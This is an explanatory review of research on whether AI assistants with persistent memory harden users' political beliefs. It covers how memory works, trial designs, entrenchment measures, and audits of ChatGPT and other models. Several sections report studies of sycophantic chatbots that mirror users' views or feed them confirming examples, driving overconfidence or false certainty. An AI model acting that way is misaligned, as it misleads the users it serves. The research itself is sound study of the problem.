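# Measuring whether AI assistants with persistent memory entrench users' political beliefs

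## How assistants remember users, and why this might harden political views

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent replies. Until 2024, most conversations started without any information from earlier ones. Most major assistants now have persistent memory, which means they keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones.

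Memory makes assistants more useful, but an assistant with a note that its user votes Republican or distrusts newspapers may fit its answers to that user. Over months, the user's views might harden. Entrenchment here means that the assistant moves a person's belief further in the direction it already leaned, or makes the person more certain or more resistant to counter-evidence. As of December 2026, researchers appear not to have completed a trial that tests for this over weeks or months. Designing one takes some knowledge of how memory works, because the trial would switch memory on and off, and memory is software with several parts.

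### How a memory gets into an answer

The model itself does not normally change between chats, but the text that goes into it does. Before the model writes anything, the assistant's software assembles a document, called the context, from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the user's newest message. Memory is usually more text in that document. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, calls this external memory because the information is kept in a separate store until software fetches it. The alternative is to embed the information in the model.

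*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) splits an assistant's memory system into four stages: contents, retrieval, representation and delivery. For example, a user asks for help with a letter and mentions that she volunteers for a Republican candidate. The system may store a record of that (contents). Weeks later she asks whether the minimum wage should rise, and the system picks the records that seem relevant to her question (retrieval). It turns them into text, such as a list or a paragraph (representation), and gives that text to the model, for instance in the system prompt or in a hidden message before her question (delivery). Political information can be lost at any of these stages. If the system never retrieves the record about the candidate, that record cannot affect the answer's slant, meaning the degree to which the answer favours one political side.

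Control over what ChatGPT remembers has shifted away from the user. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes the changes. The first version, in April 2024, kept "saved memories", which the assistant wrote down during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through many past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on that process. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the new system replaces the old list of separate facts with a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

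OpenAI's own demonstration shows how much memory can change a reply. When a user asks what to buy for an underwater photography setup, ChatGPT without memory gives a general shopping list. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends one particular part. This seems harmless for shopping, but the worry is that memory also shapes answers to questions about immigration in the same way.

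Some further details in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's help page, matter to anyone who wants to study the feature:

- Memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.
- ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every reply, only when the context seems likely to improve the response.
- Users can open a summary of what the assistant remembers, and sometimes a list of the sources behind a reply, but neither is complete.
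- Memory can shape the web searches that ChatGPT runs, so it may affect which evidence comes back as well as how the answer words it.
- Turning memory off leaves old chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

So neither the user nor an outside researcher can simply read off what the model received.

Developers also decide what is worth remembering, and their rules can cover intimate details. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) includes the instructions that its experimenters gave to Mem0, a memory tool for AI systems. The instructions list emotional states, mental health activities, family planning and "identity and self-acceptance journeys" as things to remember. They don't list politics, but "identity" could easily include it.

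ChatGPT is no longer unusual in having memory features. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) lists Anthropic, Mistral, Google (in both Gemini and Search), Perplexity, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that followed OpenAI in adding them.

### What ChatGPT stored about real users

The best evidence of what a real memory store contains comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied records donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users. The users had requested their records under the GDPR, the European data-protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries in the records of 65 of the 80 users.

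ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers searched the users' messages for words like "remember", "store" and "note that", and found them in only 84 cases. A keyword search will miss some requests and wrongly count some other messages as requests, but too few to change the overall finding.

About half the entries (52%) contained something psychological about the user. Nearly three quarters of these recorded desires, meaning goals and preferences, and only 11% (about 6% of all entries) recorded beliefs. "Belief" is a broad category here, and one of the paper's examples is a user's reliance on ChatGPT for health advice. Data in the GDPR's most protected class, which includes political opinions, health, religion and some other matters, appeared in 7% of entries, most often because of health. The 7% is rough, because another language model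 did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time. Still, explicit political opinions were probably rare in these stores. An assistant may not need them, because a job, a home town and a church can give a fair idea of how someone votes.

Dash and colleagues had a model grade each entry against the user's full history. It rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had typed, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, a participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. An assistant could similarly record that someone opposes gun control because they asked for the best arguments against it, perhaps to rebut them.

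The sample was small, mostly American and European, and nearly three quarters male, and every participant had held at least 100 conversations. The entries come from the saved-memories system, and no comparable study covers the profiles that dreaming now produces, which draw on far more of what users say.

### How many people ask assistants about politics

Roughly half of US adults use chatbots. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 42% said they used them to search for information. Estimates of political use range from 8% to 44%. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults were asking chatbots for election information in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn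 about politics, which leaves 44% who do. Metaxa and Engler cite another March poll in which 39% had used AI at least rarely to understand politics.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Information about one election is a much narrower topic than politics in general, which for Verasight's respondents included checking a claim they had seen online. The results depend just as much on how often someone must use AI to be counted. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August in which 3% of adults got news from chatbots often, 15% at least sometimes, and 35% if one also counts "rarely". Gallup's May polling, which Semafor reported in *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), has the same spread, with 7% relying on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount and 57% not using it for news at all.

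The format of a question affects how many people report using chatbots for news or politics. In February, when Pew offered a list of purposes, 13% said they ever used chatbots to get news. Yet on the frequency scale that Haner reports, 25% had already given an answer other than "never" in 2025. Growth in use can't explain the difference, because the later figure is lower. It is more likely that a scale with "rarely" on it picks up people who would not tick a box. Verasight asked people their reason for using chatbots to learn about politics, with "I never use" them as one of the options, which may nudge a few people who are unsure towards yes. Other polls ask about plans. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of voters expected to seek information from chatbots for the midterms.

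The low figures are the relevant ones for a study of entrenchment, because memory is unlikely to have much effect on someone who asks about politics twice a year. But 8% of US adults is still about 20 million people, and the share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year.

### Two links, and a rival expectation

The worry is that memory changes the answers a person gets, and that those answers change what the person believes. There is separate evidence for each step. Hagar found that a stored note of Republican identity or of distrust in the media moved an assistant's cited sources to the right, and several experiments have found that chatbots can shift political attitudes. For memory to entrench beliefs, both steps must happen together in the same people, and the shift must be towards what they already thought. If the slant in the answers is too faint for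 anyone to notice or absorb, beliefs won't change.

An agreeable answer may harden a view even when the user has learned nothing new. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, a trial that researchers at University College London have registered, starts from one possible explanation, which is that users may not allow for the answer's dependence on their own earlier opinions. In a made-up example, a user thinks it 70% likely that a tariff will raise prices, which is odds of 7 to 3. She asks the assistant, which says yes. She treats this as an independent opinion that is twice as likely to be yes if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds double to 14 to 3, or 82%. But if the assistant said yes because her view was in its memory, it would have said yes whether or not the claim was true, and she should have stayed at 70%. A second conversation of the same kind takes her to 90%. The assistant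 can then add her more confident statements to its memory. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University describe this sort of feedback loop, in which users grow steadily more confident, in a study that the Columbia Journalism Review discussed in April 2026.

There is also a reasonable argument that assistants might moderate people's political views. Social media feeds are full of partisans, whereas the companies behind the main assistants want their products to be balanced. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" and that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias. They also cite an experiment in which language models improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did, and another in which a model adapted for the purpose slightly reduced false beliefs about stolen elections. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or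 More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, contrasts this "deliberative moderation" with "sycophantic mirroring". Sycophancy is agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or merits warrant, and mirroring is presenting a topic from the user's viewpoint, with or without open agreement. According to the proposal, nobody has adequately tested either expectation over a politically meaningful period.

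Both could be right. Suppose an assistant without memory moves committed partisans three points towards the centre on a 100-point scale, and the same assistant with memory moves them only one point. Both versions would moderate users' views, but memory would undo most of the effect. Memory could even help in some cases, because it can also store a user's request that the assistant argue back. Isolating the effect of memory therefore requires comparing the same assistant with and without it.

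### Why heavy and light users are the wrong comparison

Heavy and light users of an assistant with memory can differ in how extreme their political views are even when memory has no effect on those views, so the easiest test for entrenchment, a survey comparing the two groups, can be misleading.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are political enthusiasts who score 8 out of 10 on a scale of extremity, and the other 800 score 4. Enthusiasts have more political questions, so 60% of them become heavy users of the assistant, compared with 20% of the others. The heavy users are 120 enthusiasts and 160 others, with an average score of 5.7. The light users are 80 enthusiasts and 640 others, with an average of 4.4. A survey would show that heavy users are about 1.3 points more extreme, even if the assistant had not changed anyone's views.

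People who use chatbots for politics differ from those who don't. In the Verasight survey, 65% of people aged 65 and over never used chatbots for politics, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes the voters who turn to chatbots as disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian. A researcher can adjust for age and race, but it is harder to adjust for how much someone enjoys being told they are right, a trait that could plausibly lead people both to keep memory on and to hold firm views. Following the same people over time only partly solves this problem, because enthusiasts' views may harden faster than other people's in an election year, whatever software they use.

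Randomization deals with all of these differences together. A computer randomly assigns each person who agrees to take part to an assistant with or without memory, with even odds regardless of age or temperament. With the 1,000 people above, each group of 500 will contain about 100 enthusiasts and 400 others and will start with an average near 4.8. The groups will also be similar in traits that nobody thought to measure.

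In the usual notation, Y(1) is the view a person would end up with if given memory, and Y(0) is the view the same person would end up with without it. The effect of memory on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person experiences only one of the two conditions. But the memory group's average estimates the average Y(1) for everyone in the trial, and the other group's average estimates the average Y(0). The difference between the two estimates the average effect, with some chance error that shrinks as the groups grow.

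That difference reflects every step between switching memory on or off and a change in the user's beliefs. If it is near zero, the researcher can't tell from it which step failed. People may have disregarded slanted answers, or ChatGPT may have seldom used its memory in political conversations, so that both groups got much the same answers. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher needs a record of the answers.

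## Deciding what counts as entrenchment and how to measure it

A person can become more entrenched without changing position. Someone who rated her support for a higher minimum wage at 70 out of 100 in January may still say 70 in June, but she may be more certain of it, like the other party less, or dismiss an argument that would once have made her hesitate. Researchers who record only positions would miss these changes, so a trial should measure position, certainty, dislike of the other party, and response to opposing arguments, and report each separately.

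| Outcome | Survey item | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity | "Where do you stand on raising the federal minimum wage?" (0 = strongly against, 100 = strongly for) | Distance from 50 |
| Certainty | "How certain are you that your side of this question is the right one?" (0 to 100) | The rating itself |
| Affective polarization | "How warmly do you feel towards Democrats? And towards Republicans?" (0 = very cold, 100 = very warm) | Own party's rating minus the other party's |
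| Resistance | A short argument against the person's own side, then the minimum-wage question again | Less movement towards the other side means more resistance |

Participants answer the items on position, certainty and party feeling at the start and again at the end. They read the counter-argument after the second round of items, because it will change some people's views. Supporters and opponents need different arguments, but everyone on the same side should read the same one, whether or not their assistant has memory.

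A vague question like "How confident are you in your answer?" can show rising confidence in someone who has just been talked out of a view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 US adults make choices such as how much to invest or give away, some of them after chatting with an AI for about three minutes. They asked people how certain they were that the best choice was close to their own, and how certain they were that it was on their side of a dividing line. Chatting made people more certain of the exact choice they had made but not of the side they had first leaned towards, and on average their choices had moved away from that side.

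### A score that follows each person's own side

For changes in position, the most useful measure is a reinforcement score, which is positive when people move further towards the side they started on:

score = s × (position at the end − position at the start)

Here s is +1 for someone who starts above 50 and −1 for someone who starts below it. A person who goes from 70 to 73 scores +3, and so does a person who goes from 30 to 27. The effect of memory is the mean score in the group with memory minus the mean score in the group without it.

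Suppose the group without memory scores −1.5 and the group with memory scores +0.5. The effect of memory is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0 points. A researcher who followed only the memory group would report 0.5 points, a quarter of the effect.

The control group can score below zero even if nobody's views have changed, because of regression to the mean. Survey answers depend partly on chance, such as a passing mood or a story in that morning's news. Among people who answer 80 today, chance raised more answers than it lowered, so their next answers will tend to be lower. If the average answer is near 50, people start an average of 25 points from it, and the correlation between answers on two occasions is 0.94, the expected distance the second time is 0.94 × 25 = 23.5, a fall of 1.5 points. Answers to a single question are often less stable, and a correlation of 0.8 would give a fall of 5 points. Randomization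 makes the fall about equal in both groups, so subtracting one group's score from the other's removes it. Researchers can also ask the question twice before the trial, using one answer to decide which side a person is on and the other as the starting position. Chance in the starting position is then unrelated to the side, so the control group should score close to zero if nobody's views change.

An ordinary left-right average can hide entrenchment completely. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), if memory moves Democrats from 30 to 28 and an equal number of Republicans from 70 to 72, the average stays at 50, but both groups have a reinforcement score of +2. Effects also cancel in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, although there people moved inwards. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ on an outcome. Among people who had leaned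 towards a high answer, chatting with the AI lowered choices by 0.113 SD, and among those who had leaned low, it raised them by 0.103 SD. With equal numbers on each side, the overall average would barely change, but the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.216 SD. When the groups are equal in size, this gap changes by twice as much as the reinforcement score, which is easy to overlook when comparing studies.

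Extremity can also increase when the reinforcement score is negative. Someone who moves from 60 to 20 goes from 10 points off the midpoint to 30, so she is more extreme, but she scores −40 because she moved away from her original side. The assistant may have converted her, which is different from entrenching her original view.

### Ceilings, midpoints and party labels

On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who starts at 95 can move outwards by only 5 points. If memory pushes everyone who has room 4 points outwards, but 30% of the sample already answer 0 or 100, the average measured effect is only 2.8 points. The most committed partisans, who might be the people of most interest, would add nothing to that average. More demanding statements help, because people who all rate "the minimum wage should rise" at 100 will spread out when asked whether it should rise even if some small firms close.

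The ends of a scale can also create false moderation, because even a random change to an answer of 100 can only lower it. Conlon and Schwardmann found signs of this in the three of their 30 tasks that allowed only two answers. When they replaced those answers with ratings of certainty, their estimate of how far the chats narrowed the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD.

People who start at exactly 50 have no side, so they have no reinforcement score. Leaving them out is simple, but their views may be the easiest to change. Researchers could instead ask them which way they lean. Conlon and Schwardmann gave everyone two leanings to choose from, and in 29 of the 30 tasks people's answers clearly predicted the choices of those who never talked to the AI. Whatever rule they use, researchers must assign sides before switching memory on, or memory could affect which side people are assigned to.

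Party identity is a poor substitute for a person's position on an issue. A Republican who wants a higher minimum wage starts on the "for" side. If the assistant has stored only that he is a Republican, its answers might move him towards his party's usual view. His reinforcement score on the issue would then be negative, even though memory had made him a more typical Republican. A second score, with s set by party, would detect this shift. It also helps to record how strongly people identify with a party, because a yes-or-no marker for "Republican" groups a lifelong activist with a reluctant Republican voter.

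### Telling entrenchment from learning

A positive effect isn't necessarily bad. An assistant that knows what a user has already read might find her better evidence, and she might be right to become surer. Researchers can check for this by analyzing the two sides separately, although this takes a larger sample. If good evidence shows that a tariff raised prices, people who already thought so should become surer, and people who doubted it should become less sure. If both sides become surer of opposite answers to the same factual question, they can't both be getting closer to the truth.

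Probability theory offers a more general check, called the martingale property. A person's current confidence in a claim should equal the average of her possible future confidence levels, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Kevin Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* illustrates this with a coin that someone thinks is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. If she sees one toss, heads would lower her confidence that the coin is fair to 41.7%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. She thinks heads has a 60% chance, so the average is 0.6 × 41.7 + 0.4 × 62.5 = 50%, which is her current confidence. If she could predict that the toss would make her more confident, she should be more confident already.

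So if people's starting beliefs alone predict that they will move further out, ordinary learning is a doubtful explanation. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this idea to measure entrenchment in language models' reasoning. It fits a straight line that predicts the change in a belief from the starting belief, and a positive slope indicates entrenchment. Researchers could calculate the same slope for people using assistants with and without memory. In the example above, if everyone starts 25 points from the midpoint, the slopes are +0.02 and −0.06, a difference of 0.08. An advantage of this measure is that it can include people who start at the midpoint. Strictly, though, the martingale property applies to probabilities that a claim is true, and support for a policy isn't a probability.

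Even for factual claims, a positive slope doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly. On a single question, most people may have started on the right side, so a trial needs many questions. People who started out too unsure will also tend to move outwards as they learn. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people with opposite views can both grow surer after seeing the same data without either being irrational. For example, a voter who thinks a newspaper lies can reasonably count its support for a claim against that claim. A lot of political evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious, and Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that even predictable polarization can be rational when evidence is ambiguous.

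Randomization considerably weakens these objections. Both groups include people who distrust newspapers, and both face the same ambiguous evidence outside the study. If only the memory group becomes more extreme, the cause is how memory changed the assistant's answers. Memory may still have improved the evidence the assistant gave, which is a reason to include factual questions with known answers. If people in the memory group become more certain but less accurate on those questions, learning is unlikely to explain the change. A stricter method compares people's final beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian, someone who updates exactly as probability theory requires, as *Bayesian or biased?* did for political beliefs. But that requires evidence of known strength, which a free conversation with an assistant doesn't supply.

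### Counting the same evidence twice

The main reason to expect unjustified certainty is that users may mistake their own opinions, repeated by the assistant, for independent evidence. Suppose a user's own information, taken alone, makes a claim 70% likely, and so does the assistant's. If the two are independent and equally reliable, she should end up at 84%. If the assistant's view is entirely a copy of hers, she should stay at 70%. Usually the overlap will be partial, and for such cases *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a correction that multiplies each source's log odds by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the overlap from 0 to 1. With an overlap of one half, she should end up at 76%. A user who ignores the overlap goes to 84% in every case, so her error is largest when memory has shaped the assistant's answer most.

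Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people treat correlated estimates as independent even when they have the information to correct for the correlation. They paid participants to guess the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly, but intermediaries averaged each of the other three estimates with the 12 before reporting it, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the averaging worked, so they could recover the original estimates and average them to get the right answer, 7.75. Someone who took the reported numbers at face value would average those instead and answer 9.9.

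Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 on a scale where 0 means fully undoing the averaging and 1 means taking the numbers at face value. The median barely changed when the stakes were raised (0.65), but it was 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. So people can correct for repetition when it is easy to see. Repetition from an assistant's memory usually isn't, because the user never sees the full context behind a reply and may have forgotten what she typed months ago. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022) shows, in a theoretical model of social media feeds, that imperfect recall of messages leads to double-counting and extreme opinions.

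Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, apply similar reasoning to chatbots. In their model, a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot responds with examples that would be typical if that hypothesis were true. The user treats these as a fair sample of the world and grows more confident in the hypothesis with each one. The average belief across many users doesn't shift, because the examples reflect only what the users already thought, but each user becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis she started with.

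The researchers tested this with 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a GPT-5.1 chatbot their guess and how likely it was to be right, then received another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and confidence fell by an average of 57 points out of 100. When the chatbot was told to choose sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by two", only 8.4% found the rule, and confidence rose by 9.5 points. A chatbot with no special instructions about sequences produced similar results, with 5.9% finding the rule and confidence rising by 5.4 points.

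More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), but the dropouts were far too few to explain a difference of 66 points. The bigger limitation is that people have no stake in a number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether political views, which are harder to shift, would respond the same way. Other researchers have tested sycophantic chatbots on the topics of gun control and abortion.

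Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough to prevent entrenchment. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts undecided. When the chatbot always said whatever best supported the user's latest opinion, half of the users who didn't suspect this became at least 99% sure of something false. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them did much better, but when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still made this mistake more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery was easier to spot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements also helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Checking an assistant's answers for errors would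 therefore not rule out entrenchment through sycophancy.

The best evidence against the double-counting argument comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. Their ordinary chatbot raised considerations that favoured the user's initial leaning 62% of the time, yet people on opposite sides ended up closer together. The researchers suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, so that 77% of its points favoured the user's leaning, the narrowing nearly disappeared, but the sides still didn't move apart compared with people who had no chat. Without the no-chat group, the researchers would have correctly concluded that the added sycophancy widened the gap by 0.18 SD, but they wouldn't have known that it had only cancelled out the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect. A trial of memory therefore also needs a group with no assistant.

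It is less clear that users would discount an answer shaped by memory. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants usually opened the chat by stating their leaning, so they could see what the chatbot was agreeing with. Users don't have that cue when an assistant draws on a conversation from months earlier.

### The University College London trial

Michael Thaler and Ze Wang designed *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* to test whether people make this mistake with an assistant that has memory. The registry entry of 27 August 2026 lists the trial as in development and due to run until 30 September. It contains no results. They plan to recruit 1,000 people. An AI will interview each person for five minutes about Donald Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and ask whether they expect public approval of each to rise or fall. Participants will then estimate the probability that Trump's approval rating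 on each topic will go up over the next month, and can earn a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy.

About 392 people will get help from an AI that can see their interview (Memory ON), 392 from an AI that can't (Memory OFF), and 200 will have no AI. The other 16 will get the memory setting they chose when asked how much they would pay for the feature. The main hypotheses are that memory widens the gap between people who expected a rise and people who expected a fall, both in the AI's predictions and in the participants' own. The researchers will also rerun the request behind each AI prediction with the opposite memory setting, to see directly what memory changed. They will then estimate how much weight people give to the AI. If users double-count, they will trust a prediction based on their own interview as much as an independent one.

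Thaler and Wang's plan leaves out people who had an AI available but didn't use it, and participants appear to learn their memory setting before they make that choice. If memory makes some kinds of people more likely to ask for help, the remaining groups will no longer be comparable, so the researchers should also compare all participants by the memory setting they were assigned. They also intend to compare accuracy between the groups, but with only two ratings to predict, luck will matter a lot. If both ratings fall, the group that predicted lower ratings will look better informed. And a forecast of Trump's approval is not a political opinion, since someone who dislikes Trump can still expect his ratings to rise.

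The memory in this trial is also unusually strong. The AI has the whole interview, which covers exactly the topic of the forecast, whereas ChatGPT may never retrieve the relevant note. A positive result would show that memory can entrench beliefs under favourable conditions. If even this much memory has no effect on people's forecasts, a line or two in a stored profile is unlikely to affect them in a single conversation, though small effects could still accumulate over months.

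## Testing whether memory changes the political answers people get

It makes sense to run an audit, which checks whether memory changes political answers at all, before spending months testing whether it entrenches beliefs. Researchers ask the assistant the same questions from the same account with memory on and off, then compare the replies. In a field audit, the accounts belong to real users.

### Separating memory from chance

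Assistants rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so one answer with memory and one without can't show what memory did. A careful audit has five steps:

1. Choose the questions and fix their wording. They should resemble what people really ask, but they shouldn't reveal the user's view, because the assistant could then adapt to the question even without memory.
2. Send each question at least twice with memory on and twice with it off. Use a random order and keep the runs close together, since the news and the models both change.
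3. Pair up answers from the same setting. The difference within these pairs is the noise baseline, meaning the difference to expect from chance alone.
4. Hide the setting from the judges, shuffle the answers and remove personal details that would show which ones used memory.
5. Have the judges score each answer's slant, then compare the difference between settings with the baseline.

Suppose judges score answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). Two answers without memory score −1 and 0, and two answers with memory both score +1. Pairing each answer with memory with each one without gives an average difference of 1.5 points. The two answers without memory differ by 1 point and the two with memory by 0, an average of 0.5. Memory therefore added 1.0 points of difference beyond chance. The average score also rose from −0.5 without memory to +1 with it. This 1.5-point shift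 to the right counts as +1.5 toward the user's side for a Republican and −1.5 for a Democrat. Researchers need both the added difference and the direction of the shift, because memory could change many answers without favouring the user's side.

ChatGPT retains users' opinions through custom instructions as well as memory (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025), so an audit that turns off both measures their combined effect. The audit can also influence its own results. If ChatGPT remembers the first test question about a Senate race, it may draw on that conversation when the question is repeated. Deleting each test chat before starting the next should reduce this problem.

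### What real ChatGPT accounts showed

The closest match to this procedure is a field audit by Princeton University researchers, reported in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between 31 October and 3 November, just before the midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers never shared with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

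The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was how tariffs had affected the country. Another was whom to vote for in Texas, with the cost of living given as the user's top concern. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part.

Two language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the answers on the −3 to +3 scale. They rated the four answers to each question side by side, in shuffled order, with labels that didn't show which answers had used memory.

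Answers with and without memory differed from each other by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. Memory also moved answers 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points, towards the participant's own party. That is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point and the rest not moving. The evidence for this shift is weaker, since it passed only the usual 5% significance threshold. Memory changed slant most on questions about the news.

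Some individual answers changed much more. A Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to support in Ohio's Senate race. The judges rated the answer −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, they rated the answer 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

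The Ohio answer moved towards the user's side but ended up balanced. If ChatGPT's answers lean slightly Democratic without memory, the same shift towards each user's side could make the answers a Republican gets more neutral and the answers a Democrat gets less neutral. Researchers should therefore report where the answers ended up as well as how far they moved.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about a quarter of the time if memory made no difference. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited, and suggest that the slant came from what the answers emphasized. For example, an answer about tariffs could open with higher prices for one user and factory jobs for another, while giving both the same facts and links. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited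 government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted in Tameez's (2026) item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*

How to read the 0.12 SD depends on the baseline. The researchers' summary compares it with the difference between two memory-off answers, but their design diagram also includes pairs of memory-on answers in the baseline. If memory only made answers more erratic, without changing their average, a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer would still differ more than two memory-off answers. Including memory-on pairs in the baseline removes most of this problem. The shift towards the user's party doesn't have this weakness, because erratic answers would move both towards and away from that party.

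The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that models can often access a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even when memory is off. The audit measures what memory adds to this information, which is the right comparison for a trial of memory, but it could understate the total effect of personalization.

All these results are preliminary. The CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost from 18 November, repeats the figures and the warning that they may change. The researchers have promised a fuller report with more experiments and audits, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

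### What the assistant has to know

A small average shift could mean a slight change for everyone or a large change for the few users whose politics ChatGPT has inferred. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and Penn State, suggests that whether the assistant has inferred a user's politics matters a great deal. The researchers asked 38 students at US colleges to use the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. Each student made about 90 queries, all in one long conversation.

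The researchers then had two models, GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. For each topic, a model wrote one explanation with the student's conversation history in its context and another without it. Students saw both explanations together, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their political views. These ratings measure mirroring, which the researchers call "perspective sycophancy".

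Access to the conversation history did not reliably increase mirroring. The estimated changes of +0.18 points for Claude and −0.04 for GPT were not distinguishable from zero. Each model also guessed the student's politics, and the student rated the guess's accuracy. But very accurate guesses were associated with an increase in mirroring of about a quarter of a point for GPT and just under half a point for Claude, compared with cases where the model couldn't infer any views. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT's for 71%. Many conversations were about topics such as coursework and recipes, which reveal little about a student's politics.

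Students gave different ratings to the two explanations 48% of the time. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the students never compared two explanations from the same setting. The political test also used whole conversations, while products such as ChatGPT condense a user's history into a profile.

Jain and colleagues tested such profiles only on personal advice. They adapted scenarios from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model found no fault with the user. A memory profile raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Whole conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain much of the difference. A profile did not significantly change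 the rate for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so the effect of memory in one model does not reliably predict its effect in another.

Hagar tested how explicit a political memory has to be to change a model's answers, using TRACE, a software package he built for experiments on AI agents. He asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the midterms, with either no memory or one of nine short memories. He ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. For each question, a search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Differences in the sources an answer cited therefore came from the model, not the search tool.

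| Memory | What Hagar measured | Change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| User likes a named publisher | Publisher among the first three sources | +33 to +39 percentage points |
| User is a Republican | Partisan balance of the first three sources | +0.125 (rightward) |
| User is a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 (not statistically significant) |
| User distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about election integrity | Partisan balance | +0.123 (rightward) |
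| The same distrust memory | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 percentage points |
| User is a college professor | Partisan balance | −0.04 (not statistically significant) |
| User is a real estate broker | Partisan balance | −0.03 (not statistically significant) |

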